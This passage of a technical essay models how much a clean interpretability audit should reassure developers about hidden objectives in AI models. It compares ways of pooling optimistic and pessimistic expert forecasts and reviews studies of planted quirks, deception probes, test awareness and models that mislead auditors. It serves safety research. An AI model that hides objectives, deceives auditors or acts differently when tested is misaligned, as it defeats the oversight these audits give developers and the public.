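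The dispute over whether success on planted objectives carries over looks more like a choice between rival accounts. If either expert is right, d is near one of the two peaks, and the logarithmic pool puts almost all of its probability on the wrong values.

The optimist and the pessimist could both be wrong. Success might carry over in part, with d near 0.5, and the linear pool gives that possibility only about 1%. A modeller who takes it seriously holds a third view. It is better to add that view openly than to get it as a by-product of multiplication, because readers can then see where the extra probability came from and argue about the weight. A linear pool that gives equal weight to the optimist, the pessimist and a third expert with Beta(10, 10) has about 32% of its probability between 0.3 and 0.7.

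The logarithmic pool is easier to defend within a camp. Two pessimists who hold Beta(2, 18) and Beta(4, 16) could well be reading the same evidence slightly differently. Their pool is Beta(3, 17), with a mean of 0.15, and Z is 0.79.

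## Treating each expert as a separate model: the mixture

When two experts hold rival accounts of the same evidence, a modeller can put both accounts into the risk model whole and add a variable, M, for which of them holds. M is "optimist" with probability w₁ and "pessimist" with probability w₂. If M is "optimist", every quantity in the risk model follows the optimist's beliefs, and if M is "pessimist", every quantity follows the pessimist's. This is a mixture of expert models. For the probability p that a model has a hidden objective and the detection probability d, it gives

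mixture density at (p, d) = w₁ × (optimist's density at (p, d)) + w₂ × (pessimist's density at (p, d))

M is an ordinary variable, so evidence can change its probabilities.

For d alone, the mixture gives the same distribution as the linear pool. Integrating the mixture density over p turns each expert's joint density into that expert's density for d, which leaves the weighted average of those densities. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) calls this the marginalization property and lists it among the attractive features of linear pooling. With equal weights, d still has a mean of 0.5 and two peaks with almost nothing between them. The mixture becomes useful when the risk model has a second uncertain quantity, because it keeps each expert's beliefs about the two quantities together.

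### Two parameters at once

Suppose the optimist gives a 5% chance that the model has a hidden objective and the pessimist gives 25%. Like the miss probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, these numbers are illustrative. The chance that the model has a hidden objective and the audit misses it is then:

- for the optimist, 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%
- for the pessimist, 0.25 × 0.9 = 22.5%
- for the mixture with equal weights, the average of the two, 11.5%

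A modeller who averages each parameter first gets 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5%. This equals the average of all four combinations of the experts' parameters, so half the weight goes to two combinations that neither expert believes in: the optimist's 5% with the pessimist's miss probability, which gives 4.5%, and the pessimist's 25% with the optimist's miss probability, which gives 2.5%.

The gap also shows why 0.5 is the wrong detection probability to multiply by. The pessimist considers a hidden objective five times as likely as the optimist does, so five sixths of the mixture's probability of a hidden objective comes from the pessimist. If the AI model has a hidden objective, then under the mixture, the audit has only a 23% chance of detecting it.

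Keeping each expert's beliefs together doesn't always raise the estimated risk. Someone could easily trust audits and also expect hidden objectives to be common, and might work on audits because of that expectation. If the optimist about audits had put the chance of a hidden objective at 25% and the pessimist had put it at 5%, the mixture would give a risk of 3.5%. The modeller needs to ask the same people about both parameters to know which way the correction goes.

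In the mixture a low d goes with a high p, although neither expert thinks that p depends on d. Averaging linked the audit and the later monitoring in the same way, and *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) lists such links among the arguments against linear pooling. The link between p and d is reasonable as long as an expert who is right about one parameter is also right about the other. If the same expert is right about both with probability q, and each is equally likely to be right about either, the chance of an undetected hidden objective is

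3.5% + 8% × q

The mixture sets q to 1 and gets 11.5%. Averaging the parameters separately amounts to setting q to 0.5.

A q near 1 makes sense if an expert's two answers share a premise. For example, a pessimist may think that developers have little idea what training does inside a model, which would make hidden objectives both more common and harder to find. But some people are pessimistic about every question. If such a person is right about audits, that is little evidence of how common hidden objectives are, and q should be closer to 0.5. Experts' written reasons are the best guide to which case applies.

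An expert's other answers can also show how much weight the expert deserves. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), Mr. X phones two political science professors to ask whether Richard Nixon's legal residence is in New Jersey or California. Their full answers also cover a question about extraterrestrials, and anyone who saw the full answers would give one professor all the weight, which the answers about Nixon alone would not justify. A modeller who fixes the weights in advance, so that they can't be chosen to produce a welcome result, can't use this information. One compromise is to agree beforehand on what would disqualify an expert.

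### Drawing one expert per simulation run

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a way to do this by simulation:

1. Fit a curve to each expert's answers for each parameter. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they stretch the beta distribution beyond the range from 0 to 1.
2. Pick one expert at random, with equal chances.
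3. Draw a value for every parameter from that expert's curves.
4. Calculate the risk from those values.
5. Repeat many times and collect the results.

With the optimist and the pessimist, about half the runs would give a risk near 0.5% and the other half a risk near 22.5%. The random choice of expert represents the modeller's uncertainty, not a real process that switches between the two accounts. *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, a paper on probabilistic seismic hazard analysis by Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, illustrates the difference with five biased coins. If someone picks a coin at random before each toss, 54% of tosses come up heads in the long run. If they instead toss the same unknown coin every time, the long-run share of heads matches that coin's bias, which is not 54% for any of the five.

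SaferAI has applied the method to cyberattacks, not to audits. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine attack scenarios. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted estimated the parameters for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. Each expert had to supply about 50 estimates per round, with ranges and reasons. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other scenarios. The methodology paper describes taking a plain average of the simulated experts' estimates for each parameter, which loses the links between parameters that the procedure for human experts preserves.

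In the ransomware exercise, some experts hardly widened their ranges when they disagreed with the group, although disagreement might be expected to widen them. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and their distance from the group's average. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. The optimist and the pessimist are a more extreme case, since each is almost certain that the other is wrong.

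Drawing one expert at a time is a simple way to represent dependence between parameters. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has 45. Most risk models assume there are no such correlations. Jackson and colleagues call this assumption "rarely justified", but estimating 45 correlations would add a lot of uncertainty. The mixture needs only the variable M and its weights. It captures the correlations that come from disagreement between experts, but not correlations that an individual expert believes exist. Murray and his co-authors acknowledge, for instance, that they do not model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it.

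The mixture's mean depends heavily on the expert who expects the most harm. The pessimist's account contributes 98% of the 11.5%, and each 10 percentage points of weight moved from the optimist to the pessimist raises the mean by 2.2 points. In the ransomware scenario, the mean risk from the human experts' estimates was above the middle half of the results. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6% and warns that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. A modeller who reports 11.5% should at least include the optimist's 0.5% and the pessimist's 22.5% next to it.

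### Logic trees and model ensembles

Seismologists have combined rival models in a similar way since the 1980s. To estimate how strongly the ground might shake at a site, an analyst must choose between competing models of the faults and of the shaking they cause. A logic tree sets out these choices as branches. OpenQuake's *Logic-trees*, part of the manual for a seismic hazard program, describes a branch as one possible interpretation with a weight. The weights at each fork sum to 1, and a path from the root to a tip is one complete model. In the manual's example, three possible angles for a fault and two models of ground motion make six paths. If a tree has too many paths to calculate, the program samples some by picking a branch at random at each level.

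The layout of the tree determines whether each expert's value for p stays paired with the same expert's value for d. If a modeller makes one fork for p and another for d, each with a branch for the optimist and a branch for the pessimist, the tree has four equally likely paths and the average risk is 7.5%. If the first fork is instead the choice of expert, the tree has two paths and the average is 11.5%. OpenQuake lets an analyst attach a later fork to particular earlier branches, so a tree can use either layout.

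To assess earthquake hazard at nuclear sites, many analysts follow a procedure from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and two other bodies sponsored the committee's work in the 1990s, after two major studies of sites in the central and eastern United States reached significantly different results. The NRC's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) describe four levels of study. At Level 4, each expert or small team builds a logic tree, and a facilitator joins the trees into a mixture whose first fork is the choice of expert. Equal weights are often the default, but the facilitator has to justify them. At Level 3, the experts challenge one another's views and agree on a single tree.

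SSHAC studies also separate proponents, who defend their models at a workshop, from evaluators, who then weigh the models and build the trees. Each tree is supposed to cover the full range of technically defensible interpretations. The optimist and the pessimist are more like proponents. An evaluator who had heard both would probably build a tree with both peaks in it, and several evaluators would then disagree mostly about the weights, which would be a much milder disagreement than the one in the running example. A panel on d could aim for that milder disagreement by asking its members to represent each other's views as well as their own.

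Support for keeping several models is growing in AI risk too. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe, participants nearly agreed that the field should expect to need multiple risk models. One reason is that different questions need different models. A model built to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard reduces it most. The other is uncertainty about how to build the models. If models with different assumptions give similar answers, a modeller can be more confident in the answer, and if they don't, the gap shows which assumptions matter. On this view, the gap between 0.5% and 22.5% is itself a result, since it shows that the risk depends on which expert's account is correct.

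Jackson and colleagues cite the precedent of weather forecasters, who use Bayesian model averaging to weight each model by the probability that it is the best predictor, given its record. Forecasters can check their models against the weather every day. Audits of frontier models have no such record, so the weights in a mixture for d must come mostly from judgement.

### From experts to hypotheses

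M can represent what the experts disagree about instead of a person. The optimist and the pessimist mainly disagree about whether success at detecting planted objectives carries over to real objectives in frontier models, so M can have two states, "audits carry over to frontier models" and "they do not". To give experts something definite to judge, the modeller could say that audits carry over if the detection rate for real objectives is at most 10 percentage points below the rate for planted ones.

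Each expert then gives a probability for each state and a distribution for d within each state. The expert's overall mean is

mean of d = P(carry over) × (mean of d if they do) + P(do not carry over) × (mean of d if they do not)

Suppose the two experts answer as follows. The numbers are again illustrative.

| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that audits carry over | 0.9 | 0.2 |
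| Mean of d if they do | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Mean of d if they do not | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Overall mean of d | 0.84 | 0.24 |

These answers are less extreme than the original 0.9 and 0.1 because the question makes each expert consider a state they think unlikely. The optimist's Beta(18, 2) assigned almost no probability to the possibility that audits do not carry over, but the same person might well give it 10% if asked about it directly.

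The table also shows separately two disagreements that the overall means combine, one about whether audits carry over and one about the values of d within each state. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's probability that audits carry over but kept the same values of d, the pessimist's mean would rise from 0.24 to 0.73. If the pessimist accepted the optimist's values of d but still gave a probability of 0.2 that audits carry over, the mean would rise only to 0.42. Most of the dispute is therefore about whether audits carry over. Two other experts could have the same overall means but disagree mainly about how good the tools are, and experiments with planted objectives could help settle that disagreement.

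A hypothesis can also capture dependence within one expert's beliefs, which the choice of expert can't. Suppose the developer monitors the model after release with tools that researchers have also tested only on planted objectives. The optimist thinks this monitoring has a 20% chance of missing the objective if success carries over and an 80% chance if it does not. The optimist's probability that both the audit and the monitoring miss is

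0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.074

Multiplying the optimist's overall miss probabilities for the two safeguards, 0.16 and 0.26, gives only 0.042. Even someone fairly confident in both safeguards should therefore expect them to fail together more often than the product of their separate failure rates. Murray and colleagues describe the same method for modelling attacks. When one cause, such as the attacker's skill, affects several steps, the modeller can add it to the network as a common parent of those steps.

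The modeller can also ask experts for p in each state. If an expert gives the same p in both, that expert sees no link between how common hidden objectives are and how good audits are. Asking is a more direct way to find the link than guessing at q.

When combining the experts, it is still best to keep each one's answers together. With equal weights, the average of the two overall means is 0.54, while averaging each row of the table first and then applying the formula gives 0.56. The difference is small, but it would grow if the experts disagreed more about d within each state.

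### When every account is wrong

The main objection to a mixture is that its weights add up to 1, so it leaves no probability for accounts that nobody has listed. Seismologists have argued for years about the same problem in logic trees, whose branches are supposed to be mutually exclusive and to cover every possibility. Bommer and Scherbaum (2008), in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees can meet either requirement. According to OpenQuake, exclusivity is fairly easy to accept, but coverage is much harder because it presumes that all the alternatives are known. Marzocchi and colleagues go further and say that no practitioner believes any path through the tree is the true model.

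Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, replies that the weights can still be probabilities if nobody takes a branch to mean that its model is "true". Others read a weight as the probability that a model is the one that should be used. On that reading, M would denote the better of the two accounts, and one of them has to be better even if both are wrong. This makes the arithmetic legitimate, but if d is 0.5, the mixture would still have given only about a 1% chance to the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7.

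Marzocchi and colleagues instead treat the models' results as a sample from a wider distribution and try to infer that distribution. This works best with many models that sample the possibilities without bias, and two experts chosen because they disagree don't meet that condition.

A simpler remedy is to add a third, broad component for the case in which neither expert is right. Suppose the modeller gives 0.4 to the optimist, 0.4 to the pessimist and 0.2 to a uniform distribution, which treats every value of d as equally likely. The uniform distribution has 40% of its probability between 0.3 and 0.7, so the mixture now has

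0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%, in that range. Both peaks remain and the mean is still 0.5, but the density at 0.5 is about 150 times what it was. Engineers do something similar when they add a "leak" term to a risk network, to allow for causes that they have not modelled. Murray and colleagues recognise the importance of this term but set it to zero in their own first models for simplicity.

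The modeller should be able to defend the extra component. The NRC guidelines warn against giving small weights to views that the experts consider indefensible just to look inclusive. They also warn that distributions tend to be too narrow, because people underestimate what they don't know and published models may not cover enough of the possibilities. An intermediate value of d is defensible because success might carry over for some kinds of objective and not others, and neither camp has evidence that rules this out.

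However, no calculation can supply the weight of 0.2 or the shape of the component. The table shows how much both matter when the optimist and the pessimist share the remaining weight equally.

| Extra component | Weight | Probability that d is between 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 5% |
| Uniform | 0.2 | 9% |
| Uniform | 0.4 | 17% |
| Beta(10, 10), centred on 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |

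Two modellers can fairly claim to assume very little about d and still choose different distributions. A uniform distribution for d gives a 1% chance that the audit misses fewer than one hidden objective in 100. That chance rises to one in three if the modeller instead thinks the miss probability is equally likely to lie between 0.1% and 1%, between 1% and 10%, or between 10% and 100%.

The extra component also needs a value for every other parameter in the risk model. If neither expert is right about audits, it isn't obvious whose estimate of p to use. With the uniform component at a weight of 0.2, the chance of an undetected hidden objective is 9.7% if the component uses the optimist's 5%, and 11.7% if it uses the pessimist's 25%. The weight would depend less on the modeller if the experts gave their own probabilities that audits carry over only in part. But experts who are too sure of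 their own accounts will probably make the weight too small. According to the NRC guidelines, no quantitative test can prove that a study has covered the full range of defensible views.

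## Learning from new audit results

New audits of test models should change a combined distribution for d, but how much depends on the method. Suppose four audits produce three detections, and for now treat the audits as independent trials of the same d. The optimist's Beta(18, 2) becomes Beta(21, 3), and its mean falls from 0.90 to 0.875, because three in four is slightly worse than the optimist expected. The pessimist's Beta(2, 18) becomes Beta(5, 19), and its mean rises from 0.10 to 0.21, so the two experts are still far apart after applying the same rule to the same data.

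### Pooling before or after the evidence

A modeller can pool the experts' distributions and then update the pool, or let the experts update first and then pool the results. Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if both orders always give the same distribution. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits this requirement to Madansky. The requirement is appealing in practice because a developer's estimate of d shouldn't depend on whether it surveyed its experts the week before or after an audit.

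The logarithmic pool meets the requirement. Let L(x) be the likelihood, the probability of the audit results if d = x, and let f₁ and f₂ be the experts' densities before the audits. Updating multiplies each density by L(x), so pooling the updated experts gives, apart from rescaling,

[L(x) × f₁(x)]^w₁ × [L(x) × f₂(x)]^w₂ = L(x)^(w₁+w₂) × f₁(x)^w₁ × f₂(x)^w₂

If the weights sum to 1, the right-hand side is the original pool multiplied once by L(x), which is also the result of updating the pool. *Combining probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any number of experts and cites an earlier result that no other pooling rule has this property. If both weights were 1, L(x) would be squared, and the modeller would count three detections and one miss as six detections and two misses.

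In the running example, pooling first gives Beta(10, 10), and updating on the audit results then gives Beta(13, 11). Updating first gives Beta(21, 3) and Beta(5, 19), and their logarithmic pool is also Beta(13, 11). Either way, the pooled mean rises from 0.50 to 0.54.

A linear pool with fixed weights fails the test. If a developer surveys its panel again after the audits and averages the new answers with equal weights, as before, its mean for d is 0.54, halfway between 0.875 and 0.21. A second developer with the same experts and evidence gets a mean of 0.85 by updating the old pool with Bayes' theorem.

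According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no pooling formula, other than adopting one expert's view outright, can be externally Bayesian and also keep an event's probability the same however the modeller divides up the alternatives. The linear pool has the second property. The paper also mentions a reply from Lindley and others, who argue that a pooled distribution is nobody's actual belief and so need not behave as one person's beliefs should.

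### How the mixture shifts weight

The second developer was using the mixture, which is a weighted average of the experts' distributions. Bayes' theorem updates each expert's distribution and multiplies each expert's weight by the probability that the expert had given to the data. Experts who predicted the data well therefore gain weight relative to those who predicted it badly.

An expert with Beta(a, b) gives the first audit a probability of a/(a+b) of detecting the objective. After a detection, the expert's probability for the next one is (a+1)/(a+b+1), and so on. The miss can come in any of four places, so

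P(3 of 4) = 4 × a(a+1)(a+2)b / [(a+b)(a+b+1)(a+b+2)(a+b+3)]

- for the optimist, 4 × (18 × 19 × 20 × 2) / (20 × 21 × 22 × 23) = 0.257
- for the pessimist, 4 × (2 × 3 × 4 × 18) / (20 × 21 × 22 × 23) = 0.0081

The optimist gave the result a probability of 0.257, about 32 times the pessimist's 0.0081. Starting from equal weights, the optimist's new weight is 0.257/(0.257 + 0.0081), or 0.97. The mean of d is then 0.97 × 0.875 + 0.03 × 0.21, or 0.85.

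The logarithmic pool responds so slowly because it counts the experts' disagreement as evidence for a middle value. It would need about 126 detections in 140 audits to move from Beta(10, 10) to a mean of 0.85.

A modeller who likes the logarithmic pool can let its weights change too. de Carvalho and colleagues treat the weights as unknown quantities with their own prior distribution and learn them from data, though they warn that the data sometimes can't pin the weights down. In the running example, suppose the modeller starts by treating every weight on the optimist from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The results of the different approaches are:

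| Method | Optimist's weight after the audits | Mean of d after the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool, fixed weights | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Linear pool of the updated experts, fixed weights | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Logarithmic pool, learned weights | 0.66 (average) | 0.65 |
| Mixture | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The mixture's weights depend only on how well the experts predicted relative to each other, so the weights in a mixture of two don't show when both predicted badly. If the audits had found two objectives in four, each expert would have given that result a probability of about 6%. The weights would have stayed equal and the mean would have stayed at 0.5, with a peak on each side of it. Adding the uniform component fixes this. If it starts with a weight of 0.2 and the experts share the rest equally, two detections in four would raise its weight to 0.46. Three in four would raise it only to 0.27, since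 the optimist predicted that result well.

### When the jump is unjustified

The move to 0.97 is a success for the mixture only if the four audits test the pessimist's forecast, and the pessimist would deny that they do. That forecast, Beta(2, 18), is about frontier models. If the audits were of models with planted objectives, the modeller has scored the pessimist on cases the forecast did not cover.

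Suppose the modeller goes back and asks. The optimist expects a detection rate of 0.9 on both planted objectives and frontier models. The pessimist expects 0.75 on planted objectives and 0.1 on frontier models. To keep the sums short, treat each of these as an exact figure. The probabilities of three detections in four are then

- for the optimist, 4 × 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.292
- for the pessimist, 4 × 0.75³ × 0.25 = 0.422

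The optimist's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.292/(0.292 + 0.422), or about 0.41, and the mean of d for frontier models falls from 0.50 to 0.43. (Beta distributions as wide as the original ones would give a weight of 0.40.) The four audits now slightly support the pessimist's view, which they had seemed to almost refute.

Even this small shift is suspect because, as with seed questions, an expert gains weight only by guessing better about planted objectives. If the pessimist had also said 0.9 for them, the weights would have stayed at 0.5 even after a thousand planted audits. A modeller can avoid the problem by letting M stand for the carry-over hypothesis instead of a person, provided planted results are equally likely whether or not success carries over.

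This dispute also removes the logarithmic pool's guarantee. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) notes that external Bayesianity is relevant when the models to be combined share one likelihood and differ only in their priors. Here the optimist treats planted audits as direct evidence about d for frontier models, while a pessimist who sees no connection treats them as no evidence. The optimist moves to Beta(21, 3), the pessimist stays at Beta(2, 18), and their logarithmic pool is Beta(11.5, 10.5), which counts the four audits as one and a half detections and half a miss. The result would be the same if the experts agreed about carry-over but only the optimist had seen the audit results, so a modeller should make sure everyone on the panel has seen the same evidence before pooling.

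### Why the four teams were not four trials

Anthropic's exercise with the chocolate model also produced three successes in four, but that score can't go straight into the formula because the teams' attempts were far from independent trials with the same d.

The four teams all audited the same model with the same objective, so if that model happened to be easy to audit, every team had a better chance of success. The three successful teams also all succeeded by finding documents about reward-model errors, which made up 0.01% of the training text they could search. Jacobs's point about dependent experts applies to teams as well. If the teams' results had a correlation of 0.5, four teams would provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones.

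The four teams also ran different audits. The team that failed could only query the model through an interface and could not examine its internals. It spent more than 70 researcher-hours, while the successful teams needed between 1.5 and 31. One of the successful teams had agreed not to use sparse autoencoders, and in practice it never examined the model's internals either. So only two of the four audits fit the definition of an interpretability audit.

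Anthropic had planned those two as a single team with sparse autoencoders, but on the first morning an auditor in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the California members were awake. The organisers then split the team, putting that auditor and anyone who had seen the solution on one side and everyone else on the other. Had the auditor found nothing that morning, there might have been three teams instead of four, so the number of trials depended on the results and is a poor input to a binomial formula.

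A cautious modeller might treat the exercise as one interpretability audit that detected one planted objective. With the pessimist's original forecast of 0.1, this would still raise the optimist's weight to 0.90. With the pessimist's forecast of 0.75 for planted objectives, the weight would rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75), or 0.55. Counting four trials lowered the optimist's weight to 0.41 and counting one raises it to 0.55, so even the direction of the update depends on how many trials the modeller counts.

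### Tests on which the camps disagree

Bayes' theorem in odds form explains all of these results:

new odds on the optimist = old odds × P(result | optimist) / P(result | pessimist)

An audit result helps decide between the optimist and the skeptic only if they gave it different probabilities. If the optimist gives a 0.9 chance of detecting a real hidden objective in a frontier model and the skeptic gives 0.1, one detection multiplies the odds that the optimist is right by nine. For planted objectives, where their forecasts are 0.9 and 0.75, a detection multiplies those odds by only 1.2. If the optimist is right about the planted rate, raising the odds ninefold would typically take about 30 audits of models with planted objectives.

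*The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes an adversarial collaboration in consciousness research, in which supporters of rival theories design experiments together. The experiments have to distinguish between the theories, so each theory should make a prediction about each experiment. The paper warns that this requirement can push researchers towards testing peripheral claims. Audits of planted objectives carry the same risk, because both camps can easily make predictions about them, but they don't address the question either camp cares about most.

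**Objectives that nobody planted.** The most direct test would use hidden objectives that arose in ordinary training. A developer that discovers one without an audit, such as through an incident, could give a copy of the model to auditors who have not heard about it. The sample would be biased towards objectives that people can notice, but the optimist and the pessimist would still forecast very different results. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

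The nearest attempt studied unplanned behaviours rather than objectives. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) collected odd behaviours that open models showed on mostly real user prompts, then edited the prompts to find out what caused them. One model misread what a short piece of code would do in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. An AI agent then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour in many such cases. Its predictions were no better with access to sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or natural language autoencoders than with the transcript alone. That held for two main target models and for predictors from three companies, and a night of automated tuning by Claude Fable 5 didn't help.

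All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, so a pessimist would expect this sort of drop. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks are easier to find because they often show up in the activations as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can look for the concept that doesn't belong. The cause of an unplanned behaviour, by contrast, is usually in the prompt. The tools picked up both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

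An optimist could fairly reply that a hidden objective would presumably be active in conversations that never mention it, which makes it more like a planted quirk than a misreading of parameter names. The agent also had to predict the effect of an edit rather than flag a model, and it could read activations but not change them. The result should move some weight towards the pessimist, but it doesn't give a value for d.

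**More realistic planting.** Researchers can also plant the same behaviour in ways that increasingly resemble ordinary training. If success on planted behaviours carries over to behaviours that arise in ordinary training, the detection rate should not fall much as the planting becomes more realistic. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to build 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a fondness for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the model's original post-training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Activation oracles revealed the quirk about 41% of the time across the trained models, but only about 11% of the time in models trained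 with this most realistic method.

The pattern had exceptions. One tool did comparatively well on the realistic version of the Italian-food model, and diluting the quirk with unrelated data, which ought to make training more realistic, had no reliable effect. The models also had only about a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Still, I would give this result more weight than another success on a conventional planted objective, because the camps should have predicted different outcomes. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks to be harder to find the earlier in training they are introduced. They have not tested this, and it would make a good next experiment.

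**Model size with the tools held fixed.** If audits will fail on frontier models because those models are more capable, audits should already succeed less often on larger test models. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested this for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. It used four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. A probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.5. On clean data, the probes scored at least 0.998 at every model size. When the models answered in unusual styles, such as a pirate's, the probes did worse on larger models and no better than guessing on the largest.

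That decline came from narrow training data rather than model size, so it supports the pessimists less than it first seemed to. When Kumar trained new probes on a wider range of styles, they scored 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter one on styles they had not seen. But Kumar had instructed the models to deceive. The probes scored just as well when a model ignored the instruction and told the truth, so they may have detected the instruction rather than the deception.

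*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) looked for signs that 11 models could recognise a test. The strongest internal signal came from a model with only 1 billion parameters. In the Gemma family, the accuracy of the models' own answers fell from 77% at 2 billion parameters to about chance at 27 billion. Probes generally did better than the answers, which is mildly encouraging for people who want to look inside models. Neither study ran a full audit. Sheshadri and colleagues have released 14-billion-parameter versions of their 70-billion-parameter test models, but the two sets come from different model families, so a difference in their results might have nothing to do with size.

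**Models that mislead their auditors.** Some of the disagreement is about interpretability in particular, so a test has to separate what the tools add from what questioning alone would reveal. *Pando* (2026) does this with models that explain their behaviour truthfully, misleadingly or not at all, and compares each interpretability tool with questioning on the same budget. When the explanations were truthful, questioning did at least as well as any tool. Access to internals helped only when a tool isolated the features that drove the model's decision. The misleading models matter most here, since a model with a hidden objective is unlikely to explain itself truthfully.

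**Registered predictions.** All these tests would be more informative if both camps recorded their forecasts first. Otherwise, a pessimist can dismiss a success by saying planted objectives were always going to be easy to find, and an optimist can dismiss a failure by saying audits were never meant to find odd behaviours. The modeller then has to guess the two probabilities that determine the new odds. Kumar fixed predictions before collecting data, including that probes would score at least 0.90 on new kinds of deception if one simple theory was right. The probes scored lower, and Kumar rejected the theory. But those predictions concerned how models represent deception, not how often audits succeed. No published audit appears to have started with registered forecasts from both camps.

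For a simple forecast of ten audits, each expert could give a probability in advance for every possible number of detections, from none to ten, and state the conditions under which the forecast applies. This is useful even if neither expert changes their mind afterwards, because a modeller with a mixture can still move weight from one expert to the other. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and most of the rest called it complicated.

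## What the choice does to decisions

Tests that could settle the dispute over d may take years, and developers will keep releasing models in the meantime. For each release, they have to decide how much a clean audit should count. The method of combining the experts' opinions makes no difference to some of these decisions and reverses others. The figures in this section, like the two experts' distributions, are illustrative.

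### Decisions that depend only on the mean

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden objective before the audit (p = 0.1), the false-alarm rate f is 0.05, and the audit comes back clean. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the model has a hidden objective all the same:

- for the optimist, (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.010/0.865 = 1.2%
- for the pessimist, (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.090/0.945 = 9.5%
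- for either pool with equal weights, (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.050/0.905 = 5.5%

The linear and logarithmic pools agree because this calculation uses only the mean of d, which is 0.5 in both. The mixture also gives 5.5%, slightly above the midpoint of 1.2% and 9.5%. This is because the pessimist thought a clean report a little more likely than the optimist did, so the report moves some weight to the pessimist.

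Now suppose the developer will deploy the model only if the remaining chance of a hidden objective is at most 2%. The optimist would deploy it, but the pessimist would not, and neither would anyone who used a pool with equal weights. To find out how much weight the optimist would need, set the remaining chance to 0.02 and solve for the miss probability:

1 − d = (0.02/0.98) × (0.9 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 0.174

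The mean of d must therefore be at least 0.826. With weight w on the optimist, the mean is 0.1 + 0.8w, so the break-even weight is (0.826 − 0.1)/0.8, or about 91%. A developer who deploys after a clean audit is in effect treating the optimist as almost ten times as likely to be right as wrong.

The break-even weight depends heavily on the limit:

| Highest acceptable chance of a hidden objective | Mean of d needed | Weight needed on the optimist |
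|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | More than 100% |
| 2% | 0.83 | 91% |
| 3% | 0.74 | 79% |
| 5% | 0.55 | 56% |
| 8% | 0.26 | 20% |

At a 1% threshold, even a developer who fully trusted the optimist could not deploy based on this audit. At 5%, the decision depends on whether the optimist is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, and the choice of panel members could easily change it.

### Five models and the same tools

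The methods give different results when a developer relies on the same tools repeatedly. Suppose a flaw in training has given five of a developer's models a hidden objective, and the developer audits all five. A single detection would expose the flaw, so the worst outcome is that the audits miss the objective in all five.

If everyone knew d, the chance of that would be (1 − d)⁵. Since nobody does, the modeller has to average (1 − d)⁵ over the whole distribution. For Beta(a, b), the average is

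b(b+1)(b+2)(b+3)(b+4) / [(a+b)(a+b+1)(a+b+2)(a+b+3)(a+b+4)]

All the beta distributions here have a+b = 20, so the bottom of the fraction is always 20 × 21 × 22 × 23 × 24, or 5,100,480. The chance of missing all five is then

- for the optimist, (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6) / 5,100,480 = 0.01%
- for the pessimist, (18 × 19 × 20 × 21 × 22) / 5,100,480 = 62%
- for the mixture, the average of those two, 31%
- for the logarithmic pool, (10 × 11 × 12 × 13 × 14) / 5,100,480 = 4.7%
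- for a modeller who sets d to 0.5, 0.5⁵ = 3.1%

The last three all give an average of 2.5 misses. In the mixture, the misses tend to occur together, because tools that fail on one model will probably fail on the rest.

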